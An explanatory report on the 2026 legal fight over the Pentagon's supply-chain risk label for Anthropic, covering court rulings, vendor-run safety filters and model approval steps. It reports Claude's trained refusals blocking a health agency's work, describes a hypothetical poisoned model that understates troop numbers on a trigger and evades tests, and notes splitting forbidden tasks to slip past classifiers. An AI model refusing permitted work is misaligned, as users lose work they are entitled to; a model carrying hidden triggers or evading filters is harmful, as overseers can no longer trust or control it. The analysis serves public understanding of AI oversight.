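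Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations call for the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the department can apply the label, but Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved this task for AI to his office. Even if his assessment was sound, he was both bargaining with a supplier and judging whether it was dangerous, an overlap that separation of duties is supposed to prevent. On March 4, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

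### From remote shutdown to poisoned updates

The government's account of the danger changed as the case went on. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he left out that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

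Judge Lin treated the earlier claim as abandoned and unfounded. She also took the shift as one of several signs that officials had written their reasons to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. The officials may instead have changed their argument honestly as they learned more, since she found that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Claude works. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic the memorandum before acting on it, the company could have quickly corrected the mistake.

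The poisoning argument is much stronger than the other one because it applies even to a sealed copy. Michael could have made it on March 2 without mentioning remote shutdown.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

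Judge Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government quickly argued the ruling had no bearing on the case in Washington, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

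| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
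| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term, not on Anthropic's views |
| Notice to the company | Had to come before the penalty, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording explains only some of the disagreement. Both courts were looking at the same determination and memorandum. Judge Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, while Katsas thought they were refusing to buy on a supplier's conditions. The officials' words support both accounts. Hegseth wrote about "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", but he also set a deadline for one clause and would presumably have been content if Anthropic had signed it.

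Neither court required the Pentagon to use Claude. Judge Lin stressed that the department could choose another vendor, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors.

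The label was also narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, which barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law supported that ban. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

### Is influence before delivery a risk in itself?

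Both laws list design and production among the things a supplier might tamper with, so a supplier can break either law before delivering anything. The judges disagreed about whether restrictions that a supplier openly declares and the customer dislikes belong in the same category as sabotage.

Katsas thought that under the 2018 law they could. He started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The company has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", written principles on matters such as privacy, avoiding harm and political freedom. According to the D.C. Circuit majority, these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The argument about the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform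 as needed. On this view, the developer creates the danger in training, when it decides what the model will refuse, so the danger does not depend on remote access.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority reached this conclusion by giving two verbs their plain dictionary meaning. To "manipulate" a product is to arrange or control it skillfully, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. Neither verb implies bad intent, so what matters under the law is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

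The statute's text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, and the word would add little if every item already required malice. But readers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law describe a different kind of threat.

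Henderson took the second approach and also used the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. At the May argument, she had said that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her reading would cover a hidden backdoor in Claude but not a restriction written into the contract.

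She also said that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product. The word "risk" then adds very little, because the contractor has announced what it will do.

By analogy, if a truck maker tells the army that a speed limiter stops its trucks from accelerating past 60 miles an hour, the army can buy other trucks. If the maker hides a device that stops the engine near a certain border, it has sabotaged the army. Henderson's reading separates the two cases, while the majority's puts both under one law because in both the maker has set up the truck so that it won't do something.

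The comparison stops favoring Henderson once one considers how a model learns its limits. A speed limiter is set to a known number, but a developer can publish its principles without knowing exactly which requests the trained model will refuse, and the customer knows even less. The majority is right that a restriction can cause trouble without anyone intending it. The refusals at the public health agency interfered with its work, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant them to.

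The evidence that Anthropic had built its two red lines into the military version is weaker. The examples in Katsas's opinion are weapons of mass destruction and general principles. The red lines were contract terms, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically in Claude Gov. The refusals at the health agency came from the commercial model, which the Pentagon's classified users did not have. A company can use both trained refusals and contract terms without putting the same limits in each. It is fair to infer that a company with strong views on surveillance might one day train them into a model. The majority was willing to defer to the Pentagon on that prediction about future versions of Claude, while Judge Lin wanted some sign that Anthropic intended to act covertly.

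The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* states the government's view in its most general form, that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The think tank filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Its argument is a sensible principle for buying equipment, because military planners have to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it wants to do. It is less convincing as a reason for a penalty, because every supplier of something hard to replace has this kind of power.

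### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority has given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California ruling.

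The request for a full-court rehearing was still pending in the second half of November. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's chances are better than most because the panel was divided, a federal judge in California reached the opposite result on the same facts, and the question affects every technology company that sells to the government. Still, full-court rehearings are rare, and three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

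A reversal would probably not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, which had moved most of its classified work to other models by September. It would matter more to the developers of those models, who now have to guess whether a restriction they state openly could get them the same label.

### What the developer can do with the next version

A sealed copy of a model protects the Pentagon from changes in the developer's policy only until the Pentagon wants a newer version. For example, if the Pentagon installs a version in January and the developer decides in March that its models should no longer help choose targets, the January copy can still be used for that purpose, and the developer can't stop it. But if the developer then offers a version in June that writes better code and handles more languages but won't discuss targets, the Pentagon can't get those improvements without the new restriction.

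Officials can reject the June version, but they cannot accept the languages without the refusals, because both are in the same set of weights. They might try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, if they have the files, the skill and the legal right. Otherwise they have to give up either the improvements or the targeting help, and the January version falls further behind each month as other models improve. The developer therefore has considerable influence over what the military will be using by the end of the year, even though it has no remote control over anything in this example.

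The Pentagon at least knows about that change and can bargain over it. The June version could instead accept every request but understate troop numbers whenever a question mentions a certain port, because an engineer trained it to. A general test would probably miss this change, as with the mislabeled patrol reports. Officials could refuse the model but would have no reason to, so requiring their approval would not increase the number of people who must cooperate for the change to go through.

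The Pentagon was worried about future versions of Claude, but it did not dispute that it controls when a new model goes into service. Judge Lin reasoned that it could therefore have heard Anthropic's side before acting. This is a good answer to the claim of urgency, but it leaves open how officials would recognize a poisoned model. The judge did not need to settle that question, because the government had brought no evidence that its existing tests would fail.

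### Any developer, or only Anthropic?

The government's concession about "black box" models means that Michael's technical reasons apply to every developer. Judge Lin added that many defense IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into an ordinary software update. If these reasons were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon would have no large language models.

All the developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, which refuses to rank drone targets, is as much a "manipulated" product under the majority's definition as Claude. The 2018 law allows the defense secretary to exclude such products, but does not require it, if he determines in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He can therefore label one developer and spare another whose model refuses the same requests. This is the main worry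 of CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court and whose members include technology companies with an interest in narrow rules.

Anthropic differed from its competitors over the contract. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A developer that has promised to support every lawful use would break its word by deliberately training a model to refuse one, whereas Anthropic had said openly that it would not support two of those uses. That is a legitimate reason to prefer the other developers, but their promise is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The government itself told Judge Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasonably concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the label simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

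The government's lawyers eventually argued that the distinguishing factor was trust. They could make a serious argument for this. If tests cannot reliably detect a poisoned model, the character of the people who train it matters more, just as an intelligence service vets its officers because it cannot watch them all day. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic at length before clearing it for top secret work. By the government's own account, it changed its opinion because of the contract dispute, the company's statements to the press and one executive's question about an operation.

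Refusing contract terms and disagreeing in public are poor indicators of sabotage. A company secretly planning to corrupt a military model would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon proposed and stay out of the newspapers. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in the spring. If suppliers learn that they lose contracts when they disagree publicly, officials will hear fewer warnings about what a model cannot safely do, and the suppliers will be no more honest.

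Trusting a company also does little to protect against individuals inside it. The engineer who taught the imaginary June model to miscount troops could work for the developer the Pentagon trusts most, and its chief executive might be as unaware of the change as the generals.

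## Who runs the safety filters and who can cut off the service

Whoever runs a model's safety filter can change what soldiers get from it much faster than the people who train the model. Training a new version takes a developer weeks or months, while changing the filter that runs beside the model can take an afternoon. Analysts who got answers in the morning may then get refusals, even though the model's weights are the same. The Pentagon would have no new files to test, and checking the weights' digital fingerprint would not reveal the change.

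### How a filter decides

A typical filter is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request, and often the draft answer, and estimates how likely the text is to fall into a forbidden category, such as help with making nerve gas. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software either blocks the answer or lets it through and alerts a reviewer. The operator can move the threshold, add a category or switch from blocking to alerting by editing a few settings.

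At any threshold, a filter will miss some forbidden requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 break the rules. A filter that catches 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will stop 18 of the 20, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. If the operator raises the threshold until only 0.1 percent of harmless requests are blocked, false alarms fall to about 100 a day, but the filter may now catch only 60 percent of the forbidden requests, letting through eight a day instead of two.

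The developer takes the blame for forbidden requests that get through, while the officer loses time to false alarms, so the two would probably choose different filter thresholds even if they agreed on every rule. Military work makes the disagreement worse because a classifier trained on public chats is likely to flag an ordinary question about storing artillery shells.

### OpenAI keeps its filters

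According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company retains "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, under the agreement that brought its models onto classified networks in February 2026. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone.

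OpenAI built the arrangement around three red lines, which prohibit using the model for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The company argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. That argument is too confident, because although jamming and delays make a distant model poorly suited to steering a weapon, a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to the weapon by radio.

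The contract language that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of its limits refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to these rules as they exist today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, found some support for this claim in the contract's reference to a dated directive on autonomous weapons, but the published excerpt lacks the wording that would settle the matter.

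After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on March 2 that prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including by buying commercial data about them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the services. Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded these agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools out of analysis urgently needed for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt is reasonable, since the contract language that OpenAI published on March 2 covers surveillance but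 does not cover the agencies.

The filters may therefore protect the red lines better than the text does, but they could also block something the text allows. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's classifier blocked a lawful request, and the published language doesn't settle this. Fortune reported that before the deal Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would let the company build its own safety stack and would not force it to override a model's refusal. Within days he told them that they did not get to make operational decisions. Tillipman quotes his hope that the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

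By that account, an annoyed Pentagon can complain or switch to another supplier. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to promise the government whatever it wanted, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. Such competition could weaken a filter even if nobody uses a legal right to change it, because a company that risks losing a contract has a reason to raise its own thresholds for blocking requests.

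The answer to Tillipman's question may be in the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, but the government blacked out that section completely. The heading could refer to OpenAI's oversight of military users or to the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this means little because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

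OpenAI also says that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That would require its staff to see at least some of what the classifiers find on a classified network. Enforcing the surveillance rule with a classifier would still be difficult, because whether a request is lawful often depends on facts the request doesn't include. For example, two analysts could ask for the same summary of the same phone records, one with a court order and one without. An analyst could also split a forbidden task into many requests that each look harmless.

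Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. The news site The Information published the memo, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it in its August order. Amodei wrote it hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company for a competitor, so he was hardly neutral. The phrase is also too strong, because OpenAI's filter can block a request outright, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's systems.

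OpenAI's account mentions no official who must approve a filter update. If there is none, the company alone can change what military users get, and only its own rules prevent one employee from doing so. Users would soon notice a tighter filter because it would refuse more requests, but they would have much less reason to notice or report a looser one, since it would only give them answers they had asked for.

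### A monitor that the developer cannot read

Claude Gov has the opposite arrangement. Anthropic cannot read the monitor's risk scores or use the monitor to block a request. The court record does not establish who, if anyone, reads the scores. An inspector inside the Pentagon could use them to catch officers who misuse the model, which would be a more useful check than alerting a company that cannot judge the mission.

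By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was much looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is believable because a developer that cannot see requests learns about a violation only if somebody else reports it.

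### Google changes its filters on request

On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow the use of Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Google described the amendment as an extension of a November 2025 agreement. The Decoder reports that more than 600 employees had protested in a letter urging the company to refuse all classified work.

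Google has not published the contract, and most of what the public knows about it comes from The Information. According to its report, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract also states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

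Reuters could not verify the report. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, publicly described the duty to change filters in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the outcome "shameful". He may have learned the terms inside the company or from the press, so his post may not be independent confirmation. The report is probably right about the filters, but nobody outside the two parties can check the wording.

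The reports do not identify who in the government may ask Google to change the filter settings. A request made by the CDAO after legal review would be very different from one made by a program manager who is tired of the model's refusals. It is also unknown whether Google may decline a request it considers dangerous, or whether anyone has to record the old settings.

Google's engineers would presumably make the changes, so an official could not loosen a filter without someone at the company knowing. But that person may have no authority to refuse, and secrecy rules could make it a crime to tell the public. Changing a filter would not affect any refusals that Google trained into Gemini, unless the term "safety settings" covers those too.

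| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Claude Gov | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the filters | OpenAI | Nobody needs to, since the monitor only records scores | Google, which reportedly must adjust them when the government asks |
| Whether the developer can see misuse | OpenAI says its classifiers let it check | No | Unknown |
| Whether the developer can stop a request | Yes, by its own account | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Possibly, until the government asks for a change |
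| Main evidence | The company's account and a contract excerpt | Sworn declarations that the government did not rebut | Press reports of an unpublished contract |

### The "any lawful use" clause

All three arrangements reflect the Pentagon's push for one contract term, "any lawful use". In an AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered its acquisition chief to add standard language to that effect to every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

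Tillipman thinks this instruction covers filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms, because it describes the models themselves. She may be right, but the Pentagon then signed an agreement with a company that says it kept full control of its filters. Either officials read the memorandum more narrowly, or they were willing to make an exception when they needed a replacement for Claude. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a less ambiguous clause for civilian contracts. It would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

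The memorandum also bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's pricing and contracting office sent acquisition leaders a memo on this subject in October. Enforcing neutrality means telling a developer how its model should behave, which is in tension with the "any lawful use" demand that the developer stop shaping what the model will do.

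The Pentagon's main reason for the clause is that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors would never have such a veto. Emil Michael, as Toh and Mullins recount, concluded that the military's rules and policies cannot be left to one company. Officials answer to the president, Congress and the courts for how they use force, and a software company does not. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that defense officials also feared Anthropic might raise questions about the use of its technology at critical moments, which the company denied it would do.

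The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'* includes a statement from Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell that the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon would seem to lose nothing by giving up those two uses. But the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance, so somebody has to decide what counts as it.

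In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) notes that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, at very large scale. Parnell could call mass surveillance illegal and still permit this practice, whereas Amodei wanted to forbid it because he thought the law had not caught up.

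The developers argue that they know where their models fail. In a January email to Michael, Amodei said his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Besides warning about autonomous weapons, he wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In his February statement, he added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

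This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to listen to developers, but a weaker reason to let them decide. A company can share its test results and give a blunt warning without keeping the power to stop an operation. Anthropic's objection to surveillance also rested largely on democratic values, on which its engineers have no special knowledge. Tech Policy Press published a sensible middle position during the dispute, arguing that built-in limits can back up the Pentagon's own oversight but that decisions about surveillance and weapons belong in democratic institutions.

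Neither side's position is unusual in government contracting. Tillipman points out that vendors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the vendor's standard terms apply by default, and the agency has to negotiate for broader rights. The 2025 prototype agreements had no such default.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

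In one documented case, a vendor withdrew services from a military customer after a newspaper article. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review with help from an outside law firm.

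On September 25, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's leadership decided this about seven weeks after the article, saying that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company had promised not to look at customers' content. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

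The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first article, before the cut-off, and planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. The cut-off enforced Microsoft's terms and probably caused some inconvenience, but it is unlikely to have ended the surveillance. Microsoft had not found the problem on its own and acted only after journalists reported it.

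### The reported Starlink order in Ukraine

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, became essential to Ukrainian forces soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to a Reuters investigation published in July 2025, Elon Musk ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost communications, and a Ukrainian military official said an operation to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled as a result.

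Reuters relied on people familiar with the order. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate without specifying what was wrong, and Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals. People often confuse the episode with another from the same month, when Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, but later corrected himself because it had not been on.

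If the Kherson account is accurate, one man made the decision, his staff carried it out, and the soldiers learned of it when their connections failed. They could complain to SpaceX or ask allied governments to intervene, but they had no comparable network to switch to in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon did not sign its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine until 2023. Unit 8200 had weeks to switch and another cloud company to switch to, which mattered much more than anything in Microsoft's terms.

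A vendor-operated language model depends on its vendor much as Starlink does, and an analyst who loses access to the model may find that a whole office had built its daily work around it. Starlink is a communications service, though, so it doesn't show how a language model would fail in battle.

### What a contract can do without a switch

A developer that can block a forbidden request can also block a permitted one, by mistake or on purpose. The Pentagon's treatment of the two companies is hard to reconcile with this risk. In March, Michael accused Anthropic of being able to disable Claude during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. Days earlier, the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI, which by its own account can update the filters on a running service. Tillipman thinks officials accepted OpenAI's structure because it leaves the interpretation of the law to the government and so removes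 the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation. The structure removes a contractual reason for a shutdown, but OpenAI still has the technical means unless the blacked-out section restricts them.

Anthropic had only its contract to rely on, and enforcing a contract is slow. Under a standard federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins months or years later, it normally gets money. The prototype agreements fall outside the law that creates this process, so disputes follow whatever procedure the parties negotiated. Working through an integrator such as Palantir adds another difficulty, because the developer's rights may then depend on its separate agreement with that company.

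OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. But termination would come after the misuse and end every acceptable use too. It may also be impossible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic never tested this, and Amodei instead promised to keep its models available for as long as the transition required.

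When Google signed its deal, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. A second supplier would not have helped the troops near Beryslav, and it helps in an interruption only if its model is already running on the same network.

How much power a developer should have over a running model depends partly on how quickly the harm happens. Building a picture of millions of Americans' lives takes weeks, so a filter could alert an independent inspector and the parties could argue for a few days without the delay losing anyone a battle. An autonomous weapon may need a decision within seconds. A filter could perhaps stop a bad strike in that time, which a contract cannot, but a false alarm could kill soldiers relying on the system. The case for letting a vendor block requests is therefore much stronger for a surveillance database than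 for a unit under fire. The "any lawful use" clause treats the two cases alike, as did Anthropic's two red lines.

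## Who approves a new version for use

People outside Anthropic tested a new version of Claude before it reached classified users. Neither side disputed this in the case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the court noted that the government's lawyers relied on an Anthropic executive's account of the tests when they asked for judgment. If the tests work, a developer cannot put a bad model into military service on its own. But several people share the decision and each looks at something different, so the official who signs the final permission may never have read any of the model's answers.

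### Cloud security and impact levels

The first approval mostly concerns the computers that will run the model. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies use. The cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor, who checks things like encryption, access controls and logging, and writes a report. For military use, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, reviews the evidence and authorizes the service at an Impact Level:

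- Level 2 covers information that the public may see or that would do little harm if it leaked.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records.
- Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including material on national security systems.
- Level 6 covers information classified up to secret.

In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High, the program's strictest category, and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Top secret systems need separate approval.

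The officials who grant these authorizations see security plans, the assessor's findings and a list of weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet, but they don't need to see the model's answers. Much of the authorization can also carry over when a developer replaces the model behind an approved service, because the servers and access controls stay the same. This avoids pointless work, but it makes ChatGPT Mil's Level 5 status weak evidence about any particular version of ChatGPT.

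### Testing the model itself

For Claude Gov, the cloud host and the Pentagon both test each new model. The host's engineers can scan the files for malicious code, confirm that they match what the developer sent, and check that one customer's requests cannot leak to another. But the engineers have little basis for judging whether an answer about a Russian air defense battery is right.

The host, Amazon Web Services, is also a large shareholder in the developer, Anthropic. In its appeals court brief, Anthropic disclosed that Amazon Web Services and Google were the only publicly held companies with 10 percent or more of its stock. This stake means Amazon isn't a fully independent inspector, but it probably tests security honestly, because it would lose far more from a breach of its military cloud than it could gain from one hasty approval.

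The Pentagon's own evaluation focuses on the quality of the model's answers. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of people and of other models, known as baselines. Suppose that in summarizing 200 reports, human analysts leave an important fact out of 10 summaries, the model now in service out of 16, and a new version out of 40. The new version is plainly worse, even if it writes well.

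The testers can read every prompt and answer in their own test, but they cannot read the training data or the fine-tuning examples, and they may not know which faults the developer's trainers tried and failed to remove. If they compare the new version with the same developer's previous model, a fault that both share will look normal. Comparing it with a rival's model is more useful for finding such faults, and the Pentagon can do this more easily now that it has three suppliers on GenAI.mil.

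### Permission to run on a network

A model that has passed its tests still needs an "authorization to operate" on a particular network. An authorizing official, usually a senior officer or civilian responsible for that network, reads the reports and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which federal agencies follow on computer security, only government employees may hold this role. The official may delegate almost every task in the process, but not the decision or the signature.

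One part of the military can also accept another's authorization, a practice called reciprocity. This can save months, but the second official may rely entirely on the first, who may have been considering a different use.

| Step | Who decides | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud authorization | FedRAMP and Defense Information Systems Agency officials | Security plans, the assessor's report, known weaknesses | The model's answers and its training |
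| The host's security tests | The cloud company's engineers | The files and the software around them | Training data; whether an answer makes military sense |
| The Pentagon's evaluation | Pentagon testers, though the court record does not identify who sets the pass mark | Test prompts, answers and scores | Training data and the trainers' choices |
| Permission to run | The authorizing official | Reports and recommendations | Most of the answers, unless the official asks for them |
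| Rollout | The managers of the portal or program | Usage figures and complaints | Errors that no user notices |

### ChatGPT Mil, from award to launch

OpenAI won its Pentagon agreement on June 16, 2025, and staff first used ChatGPT Mil 441 days later, on August 31, 2026. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Gemini, officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, according to Vincent. OpenAI announced its tool on February 9, 2026. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a launch date on June 16, 2026, which the tool missed by about eight weeks. The contract dispute ended the plan to add Claude.

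The delay is some evidence that the approval process can hold up even a company the Pentagon wants to work with. It is less clear which step took the time. Tucker mentions months of security testing, but negotiations over terms or ordinary engineering problems could also have added weeks.

The rollout also happened in stages. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, and the Pentagon planned to add other features over time. A custom GPT is a version of the assistant with its own standing instructions, which staff can set up for a repeated task such as filling in travel forms. A mistake in a travel form does little damage, but an office could write a custom GPT for something more serious, and its instructions would not have existed when the testers examined the model.

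### The decisions that the law reserves for officials

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, bars agencies from hiring contractors for "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do them. Subpart 7.5 has long listed examples, including commanding troops, setting agency policy, awarding contracts, and accepting or rejecting a contractor's product. A Palantir engineer therefore cannot accept a new model on the Pentagon's behalf, even if he understands it better than any official there.

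The same subpart lists work that contractors may do but that is close to work reserved for government officials, such as inspecting goods or helping to evaluate another contractor's performance. Testing a language model fits this category. The law thus requires an official to make the final decision but lets contractors do nearly all the work leading up to it.

The regulation also covers organizational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business could distort its work for the government. A company that helps write the requirements could tilt them toward its own product, and one that evaluates its own product may judge it too leniently. A company could also learn a competitor's secrets while working for the government. Contracting officers must look for such conflicts and avoid or reduce them, for example by giving the testing to another firm. Agency leaders can waive the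 rules if applying them would not be in the government's interest.

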